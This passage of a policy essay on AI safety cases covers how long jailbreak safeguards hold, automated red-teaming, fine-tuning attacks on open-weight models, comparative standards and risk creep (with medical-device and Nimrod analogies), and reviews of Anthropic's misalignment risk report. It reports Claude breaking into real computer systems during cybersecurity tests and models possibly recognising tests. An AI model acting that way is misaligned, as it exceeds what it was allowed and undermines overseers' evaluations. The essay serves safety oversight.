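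In the terms of the example safety case, claim C3 was false on those platforms for eleven months. Red-teamers could not have discovered this by attacking filters that were running. Clymer and colleagues' evidence for C3 covers outsiders who might remove the safeguards, but not employees who switch them off by mistake. A simple check would have found the problem. Anthropic was already sending identical test requests through its own service and two cloud providers to see whether the filters blocked the same content everywhere, but it didn't do the same on the contractor platforms, which it had not considered a source of risk.

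In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. The access had been open for several weeks when an outsider tipped off the company, according to The Next Web. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

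### How much effort a break takes

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one in every system they tested. They compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. Jailbreaking the earlier model took 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness, while the later one took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

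Safeguards have improved unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking them took about five hours for biological requests but 10 minutes for other harmful ones. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. AISI concluded that the strength of the safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

AISI and Anthropic also differ on how useful a model's answers are after a jailbreak. AISI found them nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Anthropic's limited testing suggested that most jailbreaks make its models' answers worse, sometimes much worse. Both findings could be right, since AISI tested systems from several companies. But a developer whose safety case assumes that jailbreaks make answers worse would need to test this separately.

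*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much the research group FAR.AI estimated it would cost to break the safeguards of four leading models. The cost differed more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. That would stop many people, but the novice in the example safety case may have almost $30,000.

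Whether a safeguard has lasted also depends on what counts as a failure. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the US government suspended Fable 5 in June, days after its launch, after an alleged jailbreak that worked on a narrow range of cyber requests. If a narrow jailbreak counts as a failure, the safeguards may have failed within days, but if only a universal one counts, they were still holding when FAR.AI tested them.

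Automated attacks may shorten all these times. In October 2026 Anthropic reported how its automated red-teaming system compared with human entries in the bounties it ran from April 20 to September 11 that year. Across eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. These figures rank the attacks against one another and don't measure how often the system or the human entrants got a complete answer.

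Anthropic can now use automated attacks to test each new version of its filter within two days, which helps it make repairs, but other people can automate their attacks too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. After reading the August Risk Report, thezvi concluded that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubted that even AISI had come close to finding all that is possible. A filter that held against human hackers in 2025 may not hold for long against attackers with such tools. Anthropic tested three generations of its production filter in under five months of bounties, which suggests that it doesn't expect any one version to last a year.

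### Models that anyone can download

A company can't do any of this repair work once it has released a model's weights. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the harm would pass the limit after three months and the developer could do nothing about it. A developer of open models therefore has to prove that a safeguard will last without repair, which the example safety case avoids having to prove.

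In 2024 several research groups reported training methods meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, the further training that a user can give a downloaded model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two of these methods with slightly different tests and found that much of the protection could disappear, in some cases when only the random seed changed. They warned that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and advised researchers to limit their claims to the specific attacks they had tested.

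Later work has tried to prevent models from learning dangerous information. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The results also cover only the attacks the researchers tried, so a better-funded attacker might succeed.

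Newer findings are more mixed. In October 2026, AISI published a study of data filtering in open-weight protein models. AISI judged the method effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Anthropic had removed some of Claude Opus 4.6's training data to make the model less dangerous, but thought a sophisticated attacker who obtained the weights could plausibly undo this. Filtering training data probably makes misuse harder, but nobody has shown that the protection would last for a stated period against a determined attacker.

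Open models also limit how long a filter on a closed model is useful. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If biology followed the same pattern, the company's filter would be useful for about half a year before people could download an equally capable model without one. AISI calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", because governments and others can use the time to prepare.

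### Lasting protection or timely repair

Anthropic promises to maintain its safeguards and keep adapting them, but not that they will work. In its policy, it asks developers for a strong case that their safeguards are hard to circumvent "sustainably", but offers no guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". In the October edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it promises to keep the protections as rigorous as they are now, but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

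The policy does set one minimum, which is that the filters will be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. But how much a filter stops depends on the attacks it faces, and a filter as good as the 2025 one would now face automated attacks that were not available then. As with the outdated baseline in the previous section, Anthropic could keep this promise while dangerous requests got through more often.

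A promise of repair can still be valuable if the repairs are fast. Suppose an attacker needs a working jailbreak throughout a 90-day project, and each new one takes seven hours to find. If the company repairs every jailbreak within a day, the attacker needs about 90 of them, or 630 hours of work. If repairs take 30 days, three jailbreaks and 21 hours are enough. In general,

$$\text{attacker's effort} \approx \frac{\text{length of project}}{\text{time to notice and repair}} \times \text{effort per jailbreak}$$

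Halving the time it takes to notice and repair a jailbreak therefore protects people as much as making jailbreaks twice as hard to find. This is a rough estimate, because one repair may also block similar jailbreaks, and an attacker might save up several and use them one after another.

Repair times are also easier to prove than a filter's lifetime. Each jailbreak a bounty hunter reports gives the company another repair time to measure, so it can collect dozens of measurements while observing one filter for a year. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practice their response before release, which would provide some evidence even for a new model. A regulator could require, for instance, that the company had repaired nine out of ten reported jailbreaks within a week.

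However, such a record includes only the failures the company knows about. Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, but the access had been open for weeks before anyone told the company. Anthropic also took eleven months to notice that the filters were off on its contractor platforms. The company with the biology filter should therefore also have to prove how quickly it notices a break. A regulator could test this by having outside experts use a new jailbreak on harmless stand-in requests without telling the company, and counting the days until it reacts.

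## Whether comparative standards let risk build up

A company that can't show how long its filter will last may still be able to show that the filter is no worse than a rival's. Critics of comparative standards worry that risk could build up if many companies do this in turn.

Suppose a regulator lets each new model be up to 10% riskier than the one before it. If every company uses the whole allowance, the risk after *k* releases is

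$$R_k = R_0 \times 1.1^k$$

After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, although every model passed. A company that proposed the same increase in a single release would fail. Cutting the allowance to 5% only delays that increase from the tenth release to the twentieth. If five companies each release two models a year, and each compares its model with the riskiest one on the market, ten releases take a year.

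Statisticians call the same effect in drug trials "biocreep". Suppose an old drug cures 80% of patients and a placebo 50%. If each new drug is 8 percentage points worse than the last, a typical non-inferiority margin in British trials, the next four drugs cure 72%, 64%, 56% and 48%, and the last is worse than the placebo. In practice the decline should be slower, because a drug worse by the full margin rarely passes a non-inferiority test, and one worse by half the margin passes only about a third of the time. A regulator can stop the decline by requiring every manufacturer to compare its drug with the original.

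### Medical devices

The longest-running test of a comparative standard is the American system for medical devices, which dates from 1976. Most high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must prove a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with a clinical trial. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer can use a route called 510(k) and show only "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. Bench tests and a description are often enough. The manufacturer carries the burden of proof on both routes, but has much less to prove under 510(k). *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that the FDA cleared 28,246 devices through 510(k) from 2008 to 2017 and gave premarket approval to 310.

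The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an older device, in a chain going back to devices sold before 1976, whose safety nobody had systematically assessed. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found a median of 33 ancestors each, over about seven generations.

Small differences can add up along such a chain until the newest device has little in common with the oldest. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) call this predicate creep in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test, cleared in 2008, that identifies where in the body a cancer began. The test's predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a kit that screened people for illicit drugs. All three used a computer to compare samples with a database.

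### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. DePuy had not run a clinical study. Congress had meant high-risk implants like this one to need premarket approval, but it had temporarily let them use 510(k) clearance, and the FDA still hadn't ended the exception. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

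The chain of predicates ended at three metal hips from before 1976. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because so many patients needed them replaced, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). DePuy had also combined, for the first time, three features from different predicates.

About 13% of patients with an ASR XL needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements in the registry for England and Wales. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in 2010. By then about 93,000 people had received one of the two versions of the ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Implants continued to fail after the recall. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019)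 reports on 74 of these hips, followed at a Chinese hospital for an average of seven years. Surgeons had to operate again on 18 of them.

This case shows that a product can pass a comparison with a baseline that has itself failed, and that a long chain makes this hard to notice. It is not a clean example of risk growing by small steps, because the oldest hips in the chain were already bad and combining the three features was a large step. A clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the excess of repeat operations was visible in Australian data after nine months. The bench tests did not reveal it. According to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, the failed metal hips that manufacturers later examined had worn more than predicted from the tests submitted before clearance.

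The FDA eventually moved these hips to the absolute standard. A panel of its advisers had recommended in 2001 that they stay in the high-risk class, according to the FDA's 2016 order, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval*. The order required manufacturers to apply for premarket approval by May 18, 2016 or stop selling the hips. No total hip replacement of this kind now has approval. The FDA has also helped develop harsher wear tests.

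### What the recalls show

The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to review the whole route. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute concluded that 510(k), with some exceptions, was "not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness of medical devices", and that it could not do so as long as manufacturers only had to match any previously cleared device. Even among devices with new technological features, the FDA had found 99.5% substantially equivalent. The Institute wanted Congress to replace the route once there was enough information to design a better one. Fifteen years later, most new devices still reach the market through 510(k).

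The same committee saw no public health crisis. It thought long clinical use gave some confidence in the older devices, and it found 510(k) faster and cheaper than premarket approval for both manufacturers and the FDA. In the decade that Dubin and colleagues studied, the FDA cleared about 2,800 devices a year through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to about 31. Holding every device to the stricter standard would have meant about 90 times as many premarket approvals.

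Most cleared devices have also never been recalled. By the end of 2019, manufacturers had recalled 10.7% of the 510(k) devices at least once, and 0.8% had a class I recall, the category for the most dangerous faults. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found similar recall rates among devices cleared through 2023, at 6.2% for plastic surgery devices and 11.4% for other devices.

Devices with premarket approval did worse, with 27.1% recalled and 5.2% subject to a class I recall. The devices that need premarket approval are the riskiest ones and the FDA watches them more closely, so their higher recall rates don't show that the comparative standard is safer. Earlier studies attributed most recalls to 510(k), but according to Dubin and colleagues, most of those studies didn't account for how many more 510(k) devices there are or how long each device had been on sale.

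Comparing 510(k) devices with one another is more informative. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices based on a predicate with a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves. Manufacturers may choose such predicates because a voluntary recall doesn't disqualify a device, as UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains. The recalled device remains eligible as a predicate unless the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court rules against it.

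A second study, reported by MedTech Dive, found fewer recalls among devices with older predicates. That might be because such devices are fewer steps from a proven design, or because old predicates tend to belong to simple, well-understood kinds of device. Overall, there is good evidence that new devices inherit the flaws of their predicates, but none of these studies shows risk rising steadily from one generation to the next.

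The absolute standard hasn't ensured durability either. In *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, Craven (2026) reports on a study of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval, 35% of which had a serious recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main studies behind the approvals typically lasted six to nine months.

### What a company must know about its rival

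The FDA has a file on most predicates, so it can check a manufacturer's comparison. An AI company that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker has no such file on the rival. Williams and colleagues describe three things the company would have to establish, and found that the companies' published policies don't explain how to establish any of them.

The company must show that the rival's model has reached a dangerous level of ability. If it relies on what the rival has published, the tests may not be comparable with its own, and the rival may have exaggerated to impress customers. The company must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Two companies can achieve the same protection in different ways, so an outsider who sees a weak filter might not know that the rival trained its model to refuse. Companies don't seem to have rigorous ways of measuring even their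 own safeguards.

Finally, the company must show that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It would have to decide what counts as a meaningful increase, which safeguards to relax, and by how much. If it has an independent 80% chance of getting each judgment right, it has only a 51% chance of getting all three right.

Bias makes this worse, because the company saves money if it concludes that its rival is careless. But even unbiased measurements can push standards down. Suppose five rivals have filters that each let through exactly 10% of dangerous requests, and the company measures each one with a standard error of two percentage points. The worst of the five measurements will average about 12.3%. A company that matches the worst measurement will therefore weaken its filter to about 12.3% on average, although every rival's filter lets through only 10%. The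 next company to measure its rivals will then find a filter that really does let through more than 10%.

The conditions described earlier for total risk to stay level are easiest to meet when a rival has already released the weights of an equally capable model. Even then, some attackers may lack the computing power or skill to run it. If the rival instead hosts its model, it might repair its filter next week, and the company would have to restore its own safeguards at the same time.

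*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes justifying a release of model weights by comparison with earlier releases, because a company can't restore its safeguards after releasing the weights. It also warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially.

### Baselines with and without AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

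In the earlier example, volunteers with only an internet search got 15% of the steps of a laboratory procedure right. If the standard allows each new model to raise the previous model's score by up to five points, seven releases can bring the score to 50% without any model failing. If internet search remained the baseline, the second model would fail, because its score of 25% would be ten points above that baseline.

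The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that comparative standards could let risk build up, which it calls "risk creep". In its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), it adds that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everybody.

Practice has been slow to improve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found in April that developers still used inconsistent baselines. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defended comparison for open models but acknowledged that most evaluations still don't systematically compare these models with what people can already get elsewhere. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell how much risk has already built up.

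Koessler and colleagues would state any allowed increase in risk as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn against counting the models that rivals are expected to release, because every company could then behave recklessly on the expectation that the others would.

### Other people's recklessness

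Some critics think the comparison is wrong in principle, however well a company measures the risks. If a virus laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, few people would excuse it just because a laboratory across town was equally careless.

This example shows that "no worse than a rival" can mean two different things. When the laboratories are compared with each other, neither adds risk, since both are equally dangerous. But going from one such laboratory to two raises the chance of a pandemic within a year from about 11% to 21%, so a regulator who compares those two situations doesn't excuse the new laboratory. Much of the moral objection is therefore to comparing products when the question is how much danger the public faces.

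The objection is harder to answer when the second source of danger adds nothing, as with the asbestos mines described earlier. A company could argue that a safeguard that protects nobody is a waste of money. Biosecurity researchers sometimes accept a version of this argument, judging that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds fairly little risk. But Williams and colleagues point out that this research is under strict oversight, while frontier AI is not. If every company reasons this way without such oversight, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would change nothing, even though they could prevent the harm by acting together.

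### Possible repairs

The table compares several rules that regulators or companies could adopt. In this example, the original product has a risk of 1, and ten new products follow, each as risky as the rule allows. The last column applies if all ten stay in use and their risks add up.

| Rule for each new product | Risk of the tenth product | Total risk of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% above the previous product | 2.6 | 17.5 |
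| At most 10% above the original product | 1.1 | 11 |
| Slightly safer than the riskiest rival, whose risk is 4 | just under 4 | almost 40 |
| At most 10% above the previous product, and never above 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| No worse than the safest product so far | 1 | 10 |

A baseline fixed at a past date stops risk from compounding. Anthropic used the world of 2023 as the baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, before counting safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a company might not be able to keep to a fixed baseline if its rivals don't, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline can also be too lenient. Comparing the ASR XL hip implant directly with metal hips from before 1976 might not have stopped it, because those hips were bad too. And where products have become safer, as cars have, an old baseline allows a new product to be less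 safe than current ones. For AI and biological weapons, a 2023 baseline is probably strict enough for now, but testers will find it harder to recreate as fewer volunteers remember working without AI.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival keeps companies from undercutting one another without limit, but it doesn't restrain the rival. Suppose four companies' filters let through 5% of dangerous requests and a fifth company's lets through 60%. If all five receive the same number of these requests, 16% get through overall. The four careful companies could relax to 59% and still be more protective than the fifth, but about 59% would then get through overall. The promise is therefore of little use unless something else limits how far a company may relax.

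An absolute ceiling would provide that limit, as it does in the Superfund program. With a ceiling, a regulator could let companies use comparisons for small changes and require full proof only as they approach it. But somebody has to estimate the absolute risk, and a company whose estimate could be ten times too low would have to aim for a tenth of the ceiling. A ceiling on each product also doesn't limit the total risk, as the last column of the table shows. To limit the total, the regulator would have to divide a fixed amount of risk among the companies, or lower the ceiling as more products arrive. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

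European rail regulation uses the French principle mentioned earlier, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), with a baseline that rises with the state of the art. The comparison covers the whole system, so an engineer may accept a weaker part if another part makes up for it. Each improvement becomes the new minimum, so ten successive products, each with 10% less risk than the last, would cut the risk by about 65%.

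For AI, this would mean matching the best safeguards on the market rather than the worst. The cost of breaking leading models' safeguards differs more than a hundredfold, so many companies would have to improve theirs substantially. They would also have to improve their filters as their models became more capable. If a new model makes an attacker who gets past the filter twice as likely to succeed, the filter must let through half as many attackers to keep the risk the same. A developer of open models might be unable to comply. The rule still wouldn't guarantee safety, because attackers could improve faster than the best filter.

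Whether the rail rule would keep risk from building up also depends on who has to prove that a product meets it. Suppose the best filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests, and testers send 450 requests to it and 450 to a new one. If an objector must show with 95% confidence that the new filter is worse, the objector will fail about half the time against a filter that lets through 7.5%. If regulators then use that filter as the next baseline, the accepted failure rate rises by half in one step, and risk can build up as this repeats. If the developer must instead show with 95% confidence that its filter is no worse, even an equally good filter will pass only 5% of the time, so the developer needs a clearly better one, which would push risk down.

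## Whether a developer's own case can be trusted and checked

If the developer must prove that its filter is good enough, it earns nothing until somebody accepts its proof. A fatal accident in British military aviation shows how badly such a proof can go wrong, even with an independent adviser and a customer who had strong reasons to care.

### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct in an area with no fire protection.

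BAE Systems wrote most of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It concluded that the aircraft was acceptably safe to operate. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE had left about 40% of the hazards on its list open and about 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard from the duct. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The Ministry's project team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading them properly. The Ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself, on grounds that Haddon-Cave found inadequate.

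He put much of this down to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. Writing the safety case became paperwork to confirm what everybody believed. But engineers had fitted the refuelling equipment only in 1982, for the Falklands War, so the aircraft's record before then was no evidence that air-to-air refuelling was safe. An AI company would make the same mistake if it relied on its filter's good record with an older, less capable model.

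### Arguing toward a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. In her view, even honest engineers who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She would instead ask them to look for ways the system could hurt people.

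Suppose 10% of models like the biology company's are dangerous, and its staff would write a favorable safety case for every safe model and for 90% of the dangerous ones. A favorable case would then lower the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%. If the staff would catch 80% of the dangerous models, a favorable case would lower it to about 2%. A reader therefore needs to know how often the staff, using the same methods, would recognize a dangerous model.

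Defenders of safety cases have tried to build Leveson's task into the document. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires the writers of a safety case to argue against it as well as for it. They look for reasons to doubt each step of the argument, called "defeaters", and assess whatever doubt remains. A defeater for the biology filter might be that the red-teamers wrote only in English. The company could answer it by testing other languages, but if the filter failed in Korean, that step of the argument would fail too.

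Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and others have reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. They worry more about "paper safety", where a safety case only serves to justify a decision already made. If engineers instead build the case throughout development, as in older industries, what they find can still change the product.

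Companies can also have people other than the writers review a report. Two Anthropic employees who had not written *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) wrote an internal review of it, and the nonprofit evaluator METR wrote an independent one. Anthropic (2025) says it showed both sets of reviewers the passages it withheld from the public and asked them whether withholding each was appropriate.

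A newer problem is that a polished safety case may not show that anybody understands it. Barrett and colleagues blame time pressure and the growing use of AI to write these documents. They propose that whoever approves a release should have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and say which parts they don't understand. They designed tests of this for an imaginary robotics company but haven't yet tried them on anyone. Even a crude version might have revealed that officials approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading it properly.

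### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

The fullest recent example from AI is Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. One of its main arguments rests on eight claims and is about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
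| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | Low |

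Covert capabilities are abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behavior in almost every situation, and context-dependent misalignment only in certain ones.

Claim 6 is the weakest. If a model were thoroughly misaligned and nobody knew, Anthropic thinks it only somewhat likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on claim 3, that no such model exists. Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment, in which staff test a model for signs of misalignment. Each alone supports only the conclusion that such a model is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to exist, but together they are meant to support "very unlikely".

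Combining pieces of evidence works if they are largely independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment, based on experience with earlier models, is 20%, and the model then passes two checks, each of which a misaligned model would pass 30% of the time. The chance falls to about 2% if the checks fail independently, but only to about 7% if a misaligned model that passes one always passes the other.

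Anthropic lists four limitations. One, that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, could cause this kind of shared failure. The others are that covert capabilities may be stronger than it thinks, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These limitations are effectively defeaters, and they would be more useful to a regulator if each had a trigger, such as the share of tests a model can recognize before the alignment assessment stops counting as evidence.

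Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. A model may well find errors that people miss, but Claude's opinion can't settle whether Claude can be trusted.

Anthropic sometimes reaches conclusions that don't suit it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Outsiders can't easily tell how much the change means because the ratings have no numbers.

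### What the outside reviews found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, and has more than once accepted a conclusion while doubting the case for it. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but disagreed mainly about how reliably the alignment assessment would reveal a misaligned model. The same kind of assessment supports claim 3 in the August report.

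METR's review in May was harsher. Anthropic had argued in February that there was little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating AI research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, and agreed only because of evidence that had appeared later. Anthropic would therefore not have met a strict burden of proof, although METR accepted its conclusion. By the time of the review, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months.

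*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the eight-claim argument. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. The blogger thezvi summarized the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Such agreement is useful, but reviewers who see only the company's account of its evidence can't discover what that account leaves out.

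METR found more to dispute when it had more access. It spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

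That review appeared on November 5. Anthropic still maintained after this that its newest model fell short of the threshold, but within a week of the review it told investors that it had met the threshold. It isn't clear whether the review influenced that decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog thezvi, objected that nobody could confidently say the model fell short after METR estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times.

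An outside review can also expose mistakes before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered whether these were the only ones. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling transcripts for METR in August when they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

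People outside Google DeepMind have also examined its safety case. The six reviewers mentioned in earlier sections did not settle how long its central claim, that the model lacks the ability to scheme effectively, would stay true. Barrett and colleagues, one of whom led that review, then tried to reuse the case for their imaginary robotics company, which wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. This raised three questions about timing: how long it takes to respond after detecting a problem, whether the model becomes more capable while the claim is still supposed to hold, and what to do about code in robots that have already been sold. An AI developer can't answer the last question for all the companies that use its model. Barrett and colleagues would like developers to supply safety cases that these companies can build on, but say that developers don't currently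 do so.

### Promises too vague to check

A reviewer can compare a company's conduct with its promises only if the promises are definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

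Immature science only partly explains the low scores. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between these combined best practices and the median company is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. The combined best practices would score 75% there, while the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, where much of the science still doesn't exist, the combined best practices would score only 39%.

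Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. This vagueness has legal consequences in California, where the state can fine a company for breaking its own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by writing a precise policy than a vague one.

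The scores measure documents rather than conduct, and companies get credit for having a commitment, regardless of how good it is. After an earlier round of scoring in July 2025, Google DeepMind said the ratings didn't take all of its safety work into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic has also replaced its policy since then.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a more basic criticism, that developers state judgments as facts. Collman, Rogero and Brewer found this repeatedly in five company policies from 2023 to 2025. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, but they speak only for themselves. Where Anthropic wrote that a set of protections "is appropriate" for its current models, they would insert "we believe". They also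 point out that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one.

Collman and colleagues object most to treating a list of known dangers as the total danger. Anthropic promised in its policy to make a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed substantial risk, yet the policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't understand it well enough. Claim 7 of the August 2026 report, that the list of threats is sufficient, is open to the same objection. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a probability for the total risk, including risks nobody has thought of.

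Such a number would be partly a guess, and Koessler and colleagues have warned that estimates of this kind are unreliable. Collman and colleagues reply that others could at least criticize it. I think they are right on this point, because if the developer only gives a word like "low", one reader may take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and neither will find out that they disagree. Some of their other complaints are out of date. They wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of a release, but Anthropic's biology filters later went months without a publicly known universal jailbreak.

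### Evidence before verification

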